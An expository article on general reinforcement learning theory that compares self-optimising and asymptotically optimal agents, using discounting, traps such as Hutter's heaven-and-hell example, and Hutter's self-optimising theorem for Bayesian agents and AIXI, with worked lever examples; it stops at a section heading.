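# Self-optimising and asymptotically optimal agents, and when a pessimistic agent learns the best policy

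## Acting in an unknown environment

General reinforcement learning is the mathematical theory of agents that act to collect as much reward as possible in an environment whose rules they do not know at the start. A natural way to judge such an agent is to compare it with one that knew the rules all along. *Self-optimising* and *asymptotically optimal* agents both eventually do as well as the informed agent, but the two standards differ in which past histories they cover. Several rules for choosing actions are candidates for meeting these standards. One is pessimism, which means planning for the worst case the agent considers plausible. It is not obvious that a pessimistic agent can succeed, since caution may keep it from discovering better options.

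### The loop of action, observation and reward

At each time step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The *history* is the full list of actions, observations and rewards so far. A *policy* is a rule that takes the history and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action. An *environment* is a rule that takes the history and the newest action and gives the probability of each possible observation and reward.

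*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions move its limbs and wheels or send data over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. The set-up places the agent outside its environment, which it can influence only through its actions. Leike concedes that this is accurate for a program playing chess but often false for a machine that is part of the world it acts on.

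Much of the literature on reinforcement learning works with a narrower kind of environment, the *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the latest observation, called the *state*, and the latest action. Many video games are almost MDPs. A single frame may show where a ball is but not which way it is moving. Leike notes that most games for the old Atari console become MDPs if four successive frames count as one observation.

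Marcus Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) drops the assumption and lets every probability depend on the complete history. A door may open only if the agent pressed a switch a thousand steps earlier, or the rules may change permanently at step one million. Learning methods for MDPs typically rely on returning to the same state many times and averaging what happens. But a history grows with every step, so the agent never encounters the same one twice. It has to learn by weighing whole models of the environment against each other.

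### Value, discounting and the effective horizon

The *value* of a policy is the reward the agent can expect from a given history onward if it follows that policy. A plain sum of infinitely many rewards may be infinite, so the theory gives the reward $r_k$ at step $k$ a weight $\gamma_k$ and chooses weights with a finite total. This is *discounting*. Write $\Gamma_t$ for the sum of all the weights from step $t$ on. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after history $h$, with step $t$ about to begin, is then

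$$V_\nu^\pi(h) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h\Big].$$

The *optimal value* is the highest value that any policy has from that history.

Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ turns value into a weighted average of future rewards, so value also lies between 0 and 1. Hutter points out that without this division, future values would shrink to zero over time in every environment and for every policy. Every policy would then "converge to the optimum", so convergence would not distinguish good policies from bad ones.

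The most common choice is geometric discounting, with $\gamma_k = \gamma^k$ for a fixed $\gamma$ below 1. The current step then has a share $1-\gamma$ of the total weight. For $\gamma = 0.9$ the normalising factor is 0.1, so losing a reward of 1 now lowers the value by 0.1. Losing the same reward ten steps from now lowers it by about 0.035, and losing ten such rewards in a row, starting now, lowers it by about 0.65.

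The *effective horizon* is the number of future steps that carry all but a small share $\varepsilon$ of the weight. For $\gamma = 0.9$ it is 22 steps if $\varepsilon$ is a tenth and 44 steps if $\varepsilon$ is a hundredth, and these figures don't change as the agent ages. With weights $1/k^2$, however, the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. At step $t$, about half the weight lies in the next $t$ steps and nine tenths of it in the next $9t$. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes this kind of horizon as somewhat appealing, on the grounds that people aged $k$ years seldom plan further ahead than about the next $k$ years. The choice of discount matters because some theorems hold only when the horizon grows and others only when it does not grow too fast.

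### Models, beliefs and the cost of finding out

An agent that knows its environment can, in principle, calculate the best policy. Otherwise, it starts with a *model class*, a finite or countable set of environments it considers possible. The theory usually assumes that the true environment is among them. A *prior* assigns each model a positive weight before the agent has any experience, and the weights add up to 1. The *Bayes mixture* is the average of the models, weighted by the prior. As the history grows, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a *posterior*. It multiplies each model's prior weight by the probability of the observed history under that model, given the agent's actions, and divides by the probability of the same history under the mixture.

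Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever gives a reward of either 1 or 0. The probability that it gives 1 is 0.8 under model A and 0.2 under model B. If the prior weight of A is 1/4 and that of B is 3/4, the probability of a reward of 1 from the right lever in the mixture is 1/4 × 0.8 + 3/4 × 0.2 = 0.35. If the agent pulls the right lever once and gets 1, the weight of A rises to 4/7, and the mixture probability of getting 1 again rises to about 0.54. If it gets 0, the weight of A drops to 1/13.

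The same example shows the conflict between *exploiting* what the agent already knows and *exploring* to learn more. An agent that looks only one step ahead compares 0.5 with 0.35 and pulls the left lever. Both models make the same prediction for that lever, so the agent learns nothing from the pull. Its weights don't change, and it pulls left forever. If A is true, its value at every step is 0.5 when it could be 0.8. Trying the right lever once would have lowered expected reward under the mixture by 0.15, which is 0.015 of value at $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent that looks further ahead also counts the possible later gain, but how much this makes it explore depends on the prior and the discount.

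A class of only two models is a toy example. At the other extreme, Hutter suggests that an agent with no special knowledge should consider every environment that a computer program can describe, and give more weight to those with shorter programs. The Bayesian agent that uses this class and weighting is AIXI, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls a theoretical gold standard for single-agent general reinforcement learning.

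### Traps, and environments without them

An agent that wastes a pull of a lever loses one reward, but it can still pull any lever afterwards. In the general set-up, a mistake may be permanent, because an action may lead into a *trap*, a situation with low future reward that no later action can undo. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, identify traps as the difficulty of active learning, at least when the model class is countable. Pure prediction has no traps, which makes it comparatively easy. For example, a wrong forecast today doesn't change tomorrow's weather.

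The usual way to exclude traps in MDPs is to require that the process be *ergodic*. Hutter calls an MDP ergodic if there is some policy under which the agent visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. Leike's stronger definition requires that the agent get from any state to any other in finite expected time, whatever policy it follows. A house where every room has a door to the corridor is ergodic in Hutter's sense but not in Leike's, because an agent that stands still never reaches the kitchen. From here on, "ergodic" is used in Hutter's sense.

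Environments that depend on the whole history have no states to revisit, so the condition must be about reward instead. Ryabko and Hutter judge policies by their long-run average reward. They call an environment *recoverable* if, after any finite history, some policy still achieves the best long-run average (strictly, the best upper limit of the average, which may keep fluctuating). They also define a stronger property, *value-stability*, which limits the reward lost while recovering. An agent that learns the truth after $k$ bad steps must be able to catch up with one that acted well from the start, apart from a loss that becomes negligible relative to $k$. Suppose each wrong action at step $k$ brings $k$ steps of zero reward before normal rewards resume. That environment is recoverable because the penalty always ends, but it is not value-stable, and an agent that keeps experimenting there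 may never raise its average to the optimum.

With discounted value, recovery also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Leike's version of recoverability compares two agents at a late step, one that has acted optimally throughout and one that has acted as badly as possible until then. An environment is recoverable if the gap between the best values the two agents can still achieve vanishes as that step gets later. For example, the second agent in a maze might need ten unrewarded steps to walk back to a spot that gives a reward of 1 per step, while the first agent is already there. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the walk lowers the second agent's value by 0.65, even at step one million. With weights $1/k^2$, it lowers the value by about 0.01 at step 1,000 and by less later on. The maze is therefore recoverable in Leike's sense with weights $1/k^2$ but not at $\gamma = 0.9$, although the agent can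 walk back in both cases.

### Heaven and hell

The standard example of a trap comes from Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). The agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and its first action sends it permanently to either "heaven", where it receives the maximal reward at every step, or "hell", where it receives the minimal reward at every step. The two models differ in which action leads to heaven and which to hell.

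| First action | Reward at every step under model 0 | Reward at every step under model 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that knows the true model gets a value of 1 in either environment. An agent that does not know it must choose its first action without evidence, because the history is empty. If it picks action 1 with probability $p$, its value is $p$ under model 1 and $1-p$ under model 0, so a deterministic choice gets 0 in one of the two environments. The smaller of the two values is never above 1/2 for any $p$, so every policy falls short of the optimum by at least 1/2 in at least one environment. The first reward reveals the true model with certainty, but only after the agent has taken the action that determines its value.

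A better prior does not help either. Putting a weight of 0.99 on model 1 makes action 1 a sensible choice, but the agent still earns nothing if model 0 is true. Nor does a longer horizon help, because an agent that chose wrongly loses $m$ rewards over $m$ steps. The result also holds for any larger class that contains these two models, including the class of all computable environments. Sunehag and Hutter (2015) conclude in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* that no agent can guarantee good outcomes in general reinforcement learning.

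A guarantee therefore requires changing the problem. One way is to restrict the model class to exclude such pairs. Ryabko and Hutter proved that for any countable class of value-stable environments, a single policy reaches the best long-run average reward in all of them. Another way is to weaken the standard. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* proposes judging each decision from the history the agent has reached, so that the wrong first move counts as one error rather than $m$ lost rewards. By this measure, an agent in hell makes no further mistakes, because every policy there earns the same. This is fairer to the agent, which had no information to guide its first move, but the rewards are still lost. The remaining way is to add an adviser who already knows which action is which, or at least knows a safe one.

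An agent in this predicament can follow one of four rules. Under the Bayesian rule, it picks the policy with the highest value in the Bayes mixture. Under the exploring rule, it mostly follows its current best guess but never stops testing the alternatives. Under the optimistic rule, it picks the policy with the highest value in the most favourable model it still considers plausible. Under the pessimistic rule, also called maximin, it rates each policy by its value in the least favourable plausible model and picks the highest-rated one.

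## What the two standards of long-run success demand

Whether any of these four rules succeeds depends on what counts as success. Both standards compare the value of the agent's policy with the optimal value, from the same history and in the same environment. Write $\mu$ for the true environment, $\pi$ for the agent's policy and $h_{<t}$ for the history before step $t$. The *value gap* at step $t$ is

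$$\Delta_t = V_\mu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t}).$$

The gap is never negative, and a gap of zero means that no policy could do better from that point on. An agent meets either standard if its gap shrinks to zero in every environment of the model class. It must do this with one policy, because it doesn't know which environment it is in. The standards differ in which histories they cover and in what "shrinks to zero" means when chance is involved.

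### Self-optimising policies

Hutter took the term "self-optimising" from a 1986 textbook on stochastic control by Kumar and Varaiya, and his 2002 paper gives it two versions. In the lifespan version, the agent lives for a known number of steps $m$ and there is no discounting. Let $V_{m,\nu}^{p}$ be the total reward that policy $p$ can expect over those steps in environment $\nu$, and $V_{m,\nu}^{*}$ the highest such total. A family of policies $p_1, p_2, \dots$, one for each lifespan, is self-optimising if

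$$\frac{1}{m}\left(V_{m,\nu}^{*} - V_{m,\nu}^{p_m}\right) \to 0 \quad \text{as } m \to \infty, \text{ for every } \nu \text{ in the model class.}$$

Early mistakes count here, but they matter less the longer the agent lives. Hutter sketches a plan that works for ergodic MDPs. The agent acts at random for about $m^{2/3}$ of its $m$ steps, estimates the transition probabilities from what it saw, and then follows the policy that is best for those estimates. With a lifespan of one million steps, the random phase lasts about 10,000 steps, or 1 per cent of the total. The loss per step is at most $m^{-1/3}$ times a constant that depends on the environment.

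The lifespan version says nothing about how a single policy improves with age, which Hutter counts as a weakness. An agent with 1,000 steps to live and an agent with 2,000 may follow unrelated plans. His discounted version therefore drops the lifespan and looks at future value from step $k$ onward:

$$V_\nu^{*}(h_{<k}) - V_\nu^{\pi_k}(h_{<k}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } k \to \infty, \text{ for every } \nu \text{ in the model class,}$$

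with probability 1. The probability refers only to the observations and rewards in the history, which $\nu$ produces. The past actions are arbitrary. They may be the agent's own, or those of some other agent that acted foolishly. There was a practical reason for this. Hutter wanted a conclusion about the history that the Bayesian agent produces, and that history is hard to characterise, so one usually has to prove the condition for every sequence of past actions.

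The formula still allows a different policy $\pi_k$ at each step, so it is easier to satisfy than it looks. Suppose each $\pi_k$ is the plan "explore for a while starting at step $k$, then exploit". Each plan may be close to optimal from its own starting point, but an agent that switched plans at every step would explore forever. The self-optimising theorem, part of the Bayesian answer, gets from such a sequence of plans to one fixed policy.

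### Asymptotically optimal policies

In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) kept the value gap but measured it only along the history that the policy produces. They worked with deterministic policies and environments, so each pair has only one such history. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if the gap converges to zero along this history, and *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the running average of the gap converges to zero. A weakly optimal agent may make serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of time it spends on them shrinks to zero.

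When the environment or the policy involves chance, the gap can converge in more ways. Leike lists the main ones, each of which requires convergence in every environment of the class.

| Kind of asymptotic optimality | Requirement on histories the policy produces |
|---|---|
| Strong | $\Delta_t \to 0$ with probability 1 |
| In mean | $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_t] \to 0$ |
| Weak | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Delta_t \to 0$ with probability 1 |

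He also lists optimality *in probability*, where the chance of a gap above any fixed size goes to zero. Since the gap always lies between 0 and 1, this is equivalent to optimality in mean. Thompson sampling repeatedly draws one model at random from the posterior and follows the best policy for that model for a while. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that it is optimal in mean.

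Strong optimality implies the other two. Lattimore and Hutter concede that the weak form is somewhat arbitrary. One could instead require the number of serious mistakes in $n$ steps to grow more slowly than $\log n$. They chose the most lenient requirement of this type that they thought still made sense.

### Every history, or only the agent's own

Lattimore and Hutter call the discounted version of self-optimising substantially stronger than strong asymptotic optimality, because it requires the gap to vanish on all histories, not just those the policy generates.

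Suppose a policy $\sigma$ produces the history up to step $t$, and $\pi$ takes over from there. The policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between the optimal value and its own value vanishes with probability 1 when $\sigma$ is $\pi$ itself, and self-optimising if this holds for every $\sigma$. Every self-optimising policy is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal. In both cases, the observations and rewards must come from the true environment. Otherwise the agent would have to act well in one environment after a history that could only have come from another.

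The converse fails, as a class of two models shows. Lever A always gives a reward of 0.5. Lever B always gives 0.4 in model 1 and 0.9 in model 2. An agent can pull B at step 1 to learn which model is true, then pull the better lever at every later step. Its gap is then zero from step 2 onward in both models, so it is strongly asymptotically optimal under any discount.

Now suppose that another policy has pulled A at every step before $t$, and the agent takes over at step $t$ with $\gamma = 0.9$. Every reward has been 0.5, as both models predict, so the agent knows no more than it would at step 1. It has to decide when, if ever, to try B. The losses below assume that it keeps pulling the better lever after the trial.

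| First pull of lever B | Value lost in model 1 | Value lost in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.010 | 0 |
| One step later | 0.009 | 0.040 |
| Ten steps later | 0.003 | 0.261 |
| Never | 0 | 0.400 |

A delay of $d$ steps loses $0.01 \times 0.9^d$ in model 1 and $0.4 \times (1 - 0.9^d)$ in model 2. The two losses add up to at least 0.01. Choosing the delay at random only averages such pairs of losses, so their sum is still at least 0.01. Since this bound doesn't depend on $t$, the agent's gap cannot be near zero in both models, however late it takes over. No policy is therefore self-optimising for this class at $\gamma = 0.9$.

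Lattimore and Hutter also define a weak self-optimising property, which requires only the running average of the gap to vanish on every history. No agent can have this property in the two-lever class either, because the gaps in the two models add up to at least 0.01 at every step, and so do their averages.

The obstacle is that the agent can be judged on a history that someone else filled with uninformative actions. At $\gamma = 0.9$, it then has to give up a fixed amount of discounted reward to find out what it could have learned earlier. Lattimore and Hutter make the same point about their weakly optimal policy, which explores at random in bursts of increasing length. No modification can make it weakly self-optimising, because it has to be allowed to choose its own actions.

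With a growing horizon, the loss from trying B is no longer fixed. Under weights $1/k^2$, step $t$ has about $1/t$ of the weight remaining at that point, so an agent that tries B in model 1 loses about $0.1/t$. That is 0.0001 at step 1,000 and less at every later step. The agent can therefore follow the rule "pull B if the history contains no pull of B, otherwise keep the better lever". The rule is self-optimising because its gap tends to zero on every history.

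For ergodic MDPs, Hutter shows that the same idea works whenever the ratio $\gamma_{k+1}/\gamma_k$ tends to 1. Under each of his plans, the agent ignores the past and explores from scratch for a period that grows with the agent's age but takes up a vanishing share of the horizon. The weights $1/k^2$ satisfy the condition, but geometric discounting does not, because its ratio is always $\gamma$.

This argument works only if trials are short compared with the horizon. In the class of all deterministic computable environments, an agent may have to explore for an entire horizon to find a better option. With a long horizon, exploration can then sacrifice a lot of reward again, and Lattimore and Hutter prove that for the weights $1/(k(k+1))$ no deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal.

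### When testing never ends

A single trial resolves all uncertainty in the two-lever class, so the strong, weak and in-mean forms don't differ there. They do differ if lever B's reward can increase over time. Suppose lever A still gives a reward of 0.5. In model $k$, for $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, lever B gives 0.4 up to step $k$ and 0.9 from then on. In one further model, it gives 0.4 forever.

An agent that stops testing B will miss the improvement in infinitely many of these models, and its gap in those models will end up at 0.4. So it has to keep testing B forever. But if B never improves, every test is a mistake that loses 0.01 of value at $\gamma = 0.9$. The table shows which standards the agent meets under four schedules for testing B, if it switches to B permanently as soon as B yields 0.9.

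| When the agent tests lever B | Strong | In mean | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| At steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on | No | No | Yes |
| At each step $t$ with probability $1/t$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| For two steps in a row, starting at step $t$ with probability $1/t$ | No | Yes | Yes |
| From step $2^n$ to step $2^{n+1}$, with probability $1/n$ for each $n$ | No | Yes | No |

With tests at fixed dates, the gap is at least 0.01 just before each of infinitely many tests. The tests become rarer over time, so the running average of the gap still goes to zero.

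Random single tests do better because value is an expectation, and the gap at step $t$ is measured before the agent draws its random number. A test that lowers value by 0.01 but happens with probability $1/t$ adds only $0.01/t$ to the gap. The agent never stops making mistakes, but after the early steps a mistake is unlikely at any given step.

This no longer holds when a test takes two steps. After the first pull of B, the agent is committed to the second, so the gap at that moment is at least 0.01. With probability 1 such moments recur forever, although the chance of one at any particular step goes to zero. Leike and colleagues use this to show that Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal. In their example, the agent has to take the same action twice in a row to find out whether a better path has opened. After the first of the two actions, its gap is always at least $(\gamma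 - \gamma^2)/2$, which is 0.045 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

The last schedule is contrived, but it shows that a policy can be optimal in mean without being weakly optimal. A long block of tests becomes ever less likely, so the expected gap goes to zero. But with probability 1 infinitely many blocks still occur, and at the end of each one the agent has spent about half its time so far on the wrong lever. The running average of the gap then rises back to about 0.05. The fixed dates in the first row give a policy that is weakly optimal but not optimal in mean.

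Randomness also affects what agents can achieve in larger classes of environments. Lattimore and Hutter showed that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for all deterministic computable environments under a computable discount, but their result does not cover policies that randomise. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) later presented an agent with a bounded horizon that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

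### How later authors use the terms

The meaning of "self-optimising" varies between papers. In *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2006) apply it to any policy whose long-run average reward, when it acts from the start, equals the best possible in every environment of the class. This is close to Hutter's lifespan version, but it requires a single policy for all time. It doesn't require the policy to do well after histories that other policies produced, so trying lever B once and keeping the better lever would be self-optimising in their sense.

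Even the discounted version of the self-optimising theorem has confused readers. Leike writes that the theorem became "a source of great confusion" because Hutter's 2005 book is not explicit about how the histories arise. Leike's restatement distinguishes the policy that generates the history from the policies whose value must converge on that history. A reader who assumes that they are the same will wrongly conclude that Bayesian agents succeed wherever some asymptotically optimal policy exists.

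The recent paper *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* lists self-optimisation among the properties of universal Bayesian agents and separately treats strong asymptotic optimality as convergence "on policy", meaning on the agent's own histories. This matches the distinction above, but "Bayesian agents are self-optimising" is shorthand for a conditional statement. In the two-lever class at $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, no agent is self-optimising. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) applies the term to environments instead, defining "self-optimizing environments" as those in which an agent ultimately earns as much as one with perfect knowledge.

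From here on, a *self-optimising* policy is a single policy whose discounted value gap goes to zero with probability 1 in every environment of the class, whatever the past actions were. An *asymptotically optimal* policy must achieve this only on its own histories, in the strong, weak or in-mean sense. We call the property that Ryabko and Hutter study *best long-run average reward*.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses a weaker standard than convergence, *asymptotic ε-optimality*, which tolerates a small permanent shortfall. It discusses Self-AIXI, a relative of AIXI that predicts the values of its own actions and picks the action with the highest value. According to the paper, an earlier proof that Self-AIXI is asymptotically optimal rested on unjustified assumptions, and it proposes adding random actions at a fixed rate as a remedy. An agent that keeps acting at random can't fully reach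 the optimal value. If it chose a lever at random on 5 per cent of its steps in the two-lever class, it would pull the wrong lever on 2.5 per cent of all steps, and its value in model 2 would stay 0.01 below the optimum.

### Lost reward, speed and ruin

An agent can meet either standard after a very poor start. In the two-lever class with model 2 true, an agent that pulls lever A for its first million steps before trying B gives up 400,000 units of reward but is still strongly asymptotically optimal. No finite stretch of time affects the limit, so an asymptotically optimal agent can be, in Leike's words, "arbitrarily lazy".

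Asymptotic optimality ignores the steps to which a discounting agent initially gives the most weight. At step 1, an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ gives all the steps after step 100 together less than 0.003 per cent of the weight. But asymptotic optimality depends only on performance in the limit, so poor performance in the first 100 steps, or even the first million, does not count against the agent.

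The definitions also give no rate of convergence. Optimality in mean guarantees that the probability of a gap above $\varepsilon$ eventually falls below any given $\delta$, but not how soon. In MDPs, researchers often prove *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantees, which also bound the number of steps, typically by a polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$. Leike and colleagues think such rates are probably unachievable for model classes as large as those in this theory.

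*Regret* does measure the reward lost on the way. The regret of a policy after $m$ steps is the highest total reward that any policy could expect over those steps, minus the total that the agent's policy expects:

$$R_m(\pi,\mu) = \sup_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big].$$

Rewards are not discounted, and the benchmark policy acts well from the first step. If regret grows more slowly than $m$, the loss per step goes to zero.

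An agent can have small regret even if its gap does not shrink to zero. The agent that tests lever B at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes 20 bad pulls in its first million steps if B never improves. Its regret is then only 2, although it is neither strongly optimal nor optimal in mean. Leike and colleagues give a two-lever example with the same schedule.

In the other direction, they prove that optimality in mean makes regret grow more slowly than $m$ if the environment is recoverable in Leike's sense, the discount weights are positive and never increase, and the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

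Meeting one of these conditions can make another harder to meet. Geometric discounting meets every condition on the weights, but it makes few environments recoverable, and the maze of the previous section is not among them. The weights $1/k^2$ make the maze recoverable, but their horizon grows too fast, and the agent may keep spending a fixed fraction of that horizon on exploration. The weights $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$ lie between these two. The horizon that covers nine tenths of their remaining total is about 470 steps at step 10,000 and about 4,600 steps at step one million.

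Without recoverability, even a fully informed agent may have large regret. Suppose its first action commits it either to a reward of 0.8 at every step or to a reward of 1 for 22 steps and nothing afterwards. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the second option has a value of about 0.90, so the optimal policy takes it, and an agent following that policy has a value gap of zero at every step. After 1,000 steps, however, the agent has collected a total reward of 22, when the first option would have given it 800.

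Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that walks into an inescapable "hell" also counts as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better from there. In the heaven-and-hell class, *every* policy is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal and even self-optimising, with a gap of zero from step 2 onward.

Hutter's lifespan definition gives the opposite result for this class, the clearest trap in the theory. It counts reward from the start, while his other definition counts it from wherever the agent has ended up. Under the lifespan definition, every reward lost after a wrong first move therefore counts, so no family of policies can meet the requirement in both models.

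Lattimore and Hutter say the problem appears unavoidable for learning algorithms in non-ergodic environments, and note that PAC algorithms for arbitrary finite MDPs share it. The problem matters more because strongly asymptotically optimal agents do not tend to stay out of traps. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves, under a technical assumption about the environment, that such an agent eventually causes every conceivable event either to happen or to become inaccessible. These events include the agent's own destruction.

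## The Bayesian answer: average over all models

A Bayesian agent considers every environment consistent with its experience and weights each one by its posterior probability. Environment $\nu$ has prior weight $w_\nu$ and posterior weight $w_\nu(h)$ after history $h$. The agent follows the *Bayes-optimal policy* $\pi_\xi$, which has the highest value in the Bayes mixture $\xi$ from every history.

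### Why maximise an average

The case for this rule starts from an identity that Hutter calls the linearity of value:

$$V_\xi^\pi(h)=\sum_\nu w_\nu(h)\,V_\nu^\pi(h).$$

Expected reward is a sum of rewards multiplied by probabilities, and the mixture's probabilities are weighted averages of the models' probabilities, so a policy's value in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the models. If the weights express the agent's beliefs, no policy has a higher expected reward under those beliefs than $\pi_\xi$.

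A rival policy can still do better in some environments, but only by doing worse in others. If it loses value in just one environment $\lambda$, its gain in another environment $\eta$ is at most that loss times $w_\lambda/w_\eta$. When $\lambda$ has three times the weight of $\eta$, a rival that loses 0.01 in $\lambda$ can gain at most 0.03 in $\eta$. Hutter calls this property *balanced Pareto optimality*.

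The rule needs no separate instruction to explore. With a lifespan of $m$ steps, the agent chooses its action at step $k$ by

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}(r_k+\dots+r_m)\,\xi(e_{k:m}\mid h,a_{k:m}),$$

where $e_k$ stands for the observation and reward at step $k$. The sums average over what the agent might see, and the maxima pick the best response to each possibility. If an action would reveal something that changes later choices, the formula already counts that benefit.

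Sometimes the calculation shows that exploring isn't worthwhile. Leike gives an example with 101 levers. Lever 1 always gives a reward of 0.99, one of the other levers gives 1, and the remaining 99 give nothing. At $\gamma=0.9$ and with equal prior weights, the Bayes-optimal policy pulls lever 1 forever. Over 100 steps it loses one unit of reward compared with an agent that knows the best lever. An agent that insists on finding the best lever loses about 50 units during the search, and then needs about 5,000 steps to make up the difference. The Bayesian agent isn't asymptotically optimal, because it stays 0.01 per step below the optimum forever, but it is hard to call its choice a mistake.

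AIXI applies the same rule to the class of all computable environments. Its usual prior gives environment $\nu$ a weight proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$ on a fixed universal computer. Ten extra bits make an environment about a thousand times less probable. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average value across computable environments with these weights. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior, which Leike remarks is unsurprising given how the measure is defined.

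### The self-optimising theorem

A policy that is best on average could still do poorly in the true environment. Hutter's theorem limits this risk. It shows that if *some* policy is self-optimising in a class of environments, then the Bayes-optimal policy for that class is self-optimising too, even if nobody knows what the first policy is.

To prove this, take any rival policy $\tilde\pi$ and a history $h$. Let $\delta_\nu = V_\nu^* - V_\nu^{\tilde\pi}$ be the rival's shortfall in environment $\nu$ from that history onward. Leaving out $h$ to save space, we have

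$$\begin{aligned}
w_\mu\big(V_\mu^*-V_\mu^{\pi_\xi}\big) &\le \sum_\nu w_\nu\big(V_\nu^*-V_\nu^{\pi_\xi}\big)\\
&= \sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^* - V_\xi^{\pi_\xi}\\
&\le \sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^* - V_\xi^{\tilde\pi}\\
&= \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\delta_\nu .
\end{aligned}$$

The top line adds the Bayesian agent's shortfalls in all the other models, and none of these is negative. The next line uses linearity to turn the agent's average value into its value in the mixture. The inequality after that holds because no policy has a higher mixture value than $\pi_\xi$. The last line uses linearity again, this time for the rival. Dividing by $w_\mu$ gives

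$$V_\mu^*-V_\mu^{\pi_\xi}\;\le\;\frac{1}{w_\mu}\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\delta_\nu .$$

So the Bayesian agent's shortfall in the true environment is at most the rival's average shortfall divided by that environment's weight. Both equalities depend on linearity. The minimum over models is not linear, so a similar result for the pessimistic rule needs a different argument.

If the rival is self-optimising, each $\delta_\nu$ goes to zero, but with infinitely many models they may do so at different speeds. Hutter picks finitely many models that carry all but $\varepsilon$ of the weight. The others contribute at most $\varepsilon$ to the average, because no shortfall exceeds 1. The chosen models contribute less than $\varepsilon$ once enough time has passed, so the average falls below $2\varepsilon$. This completes the proof for the lifespan version of self-optimising, which uses the fixed prior weights.

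In the discounted version the weights are posterior weights, and the bound would be useless if the weight of the true environment sank to zero. Hutter rules this out by following the ratio $z=w_\mu/w_\mu(h)$, which equals $\xi(h)/\mu(h)$, the probability of the history under the mixture divided by its probability under the truth. After one more step, the expected value of this ratio in the true environment is

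$$\sum_{e}\mu(e\mid h,a)\cdot z\,\frac{\xi(e\mid h,a)}{\mu(e\mid h,a)}\;\le\; z,$$

where the sum runs over the outcomes possible under $\mu$. The factors $\mu$ cancel, and the remaining mixture probabilities add up to at most 1. A non-negative quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value converges to a finite limit with probability 1. The posterior weight of the truth therefore stays above some positive level. Since $z$ starts at 1, the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 per cent, so the truth is unlikely ever to drop to a hundredth of its prior weight. The same reasoning keeps the combined weight of the neglected models small.

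The inequality holds at every history, so $\pi_\xi$ can be compared with a different plan at each step. From each history, $\pi_\xi$ has at least as high a mixture value as the plan that starts there, which is how the theorem gets from a sequence of plans to one fixed policy.

The factor $1/w_\mu$ weakens the bound. If the true environment has a prior weight of $2^{-100}$, the rival's average shortfall must fall below about $10^{-30}$ before the bound is informative. The agent may do far better than the bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

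### Ergodic Markov decision processes

The theorem is useful only if self-optimising policies exist. Hutter constructs them for ergodic MDPs by having the agent act at random for a while and then act on the resulting estimates. In an ergodic MDP with $S$ states and $A$ actions, random actions reach any given state within $S-1$ steps with probability at least $(T_{\min}/A)^{S-1}$, where $T_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero transition probability. The number of visits to each state therefore grows in proportion to the length $k_0$ of the random phase, and the estimates err by an amount of order $k_0^{-1/2}$. Over a lifespan of $m$ steps, exploring lowers the average reward per step by at most $k_0/m$. The losses from exploration and estimation error balance at $k_0=m^{2/3}$, which gives the $m^{-1/3}$ rate mentioned earlier.

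The Bayes-optimal policy is therefore self-optimising in any finite or countable class of ergodic MDPs, either as the lifespan grows or under discounting with $\gamma_{k+1}/\gamma_k\to 1$. This result requires only that Hutter's crude plan exists, and the Bayesian agent never carries it out.

There are uncountably many ergodic MDPs, so a countable class must leave some out. Hutter suggests using those with rational transition probabilities, which come arbitrarily close to all the others, and expects most of the results to extend to continuous families under mild conditions. Convergence can be extremely slow, because the constant in front of $m^{-1/3}$ can be very large. With ten states, four actions and a smallest transition probability of 0.1, the lower bound on the probability of reaching a given state is about $4\times10^{-15}$. This is a worst case, and most MDPs of that size are much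 easier to explore.

### Pareto optimality, and why it says little

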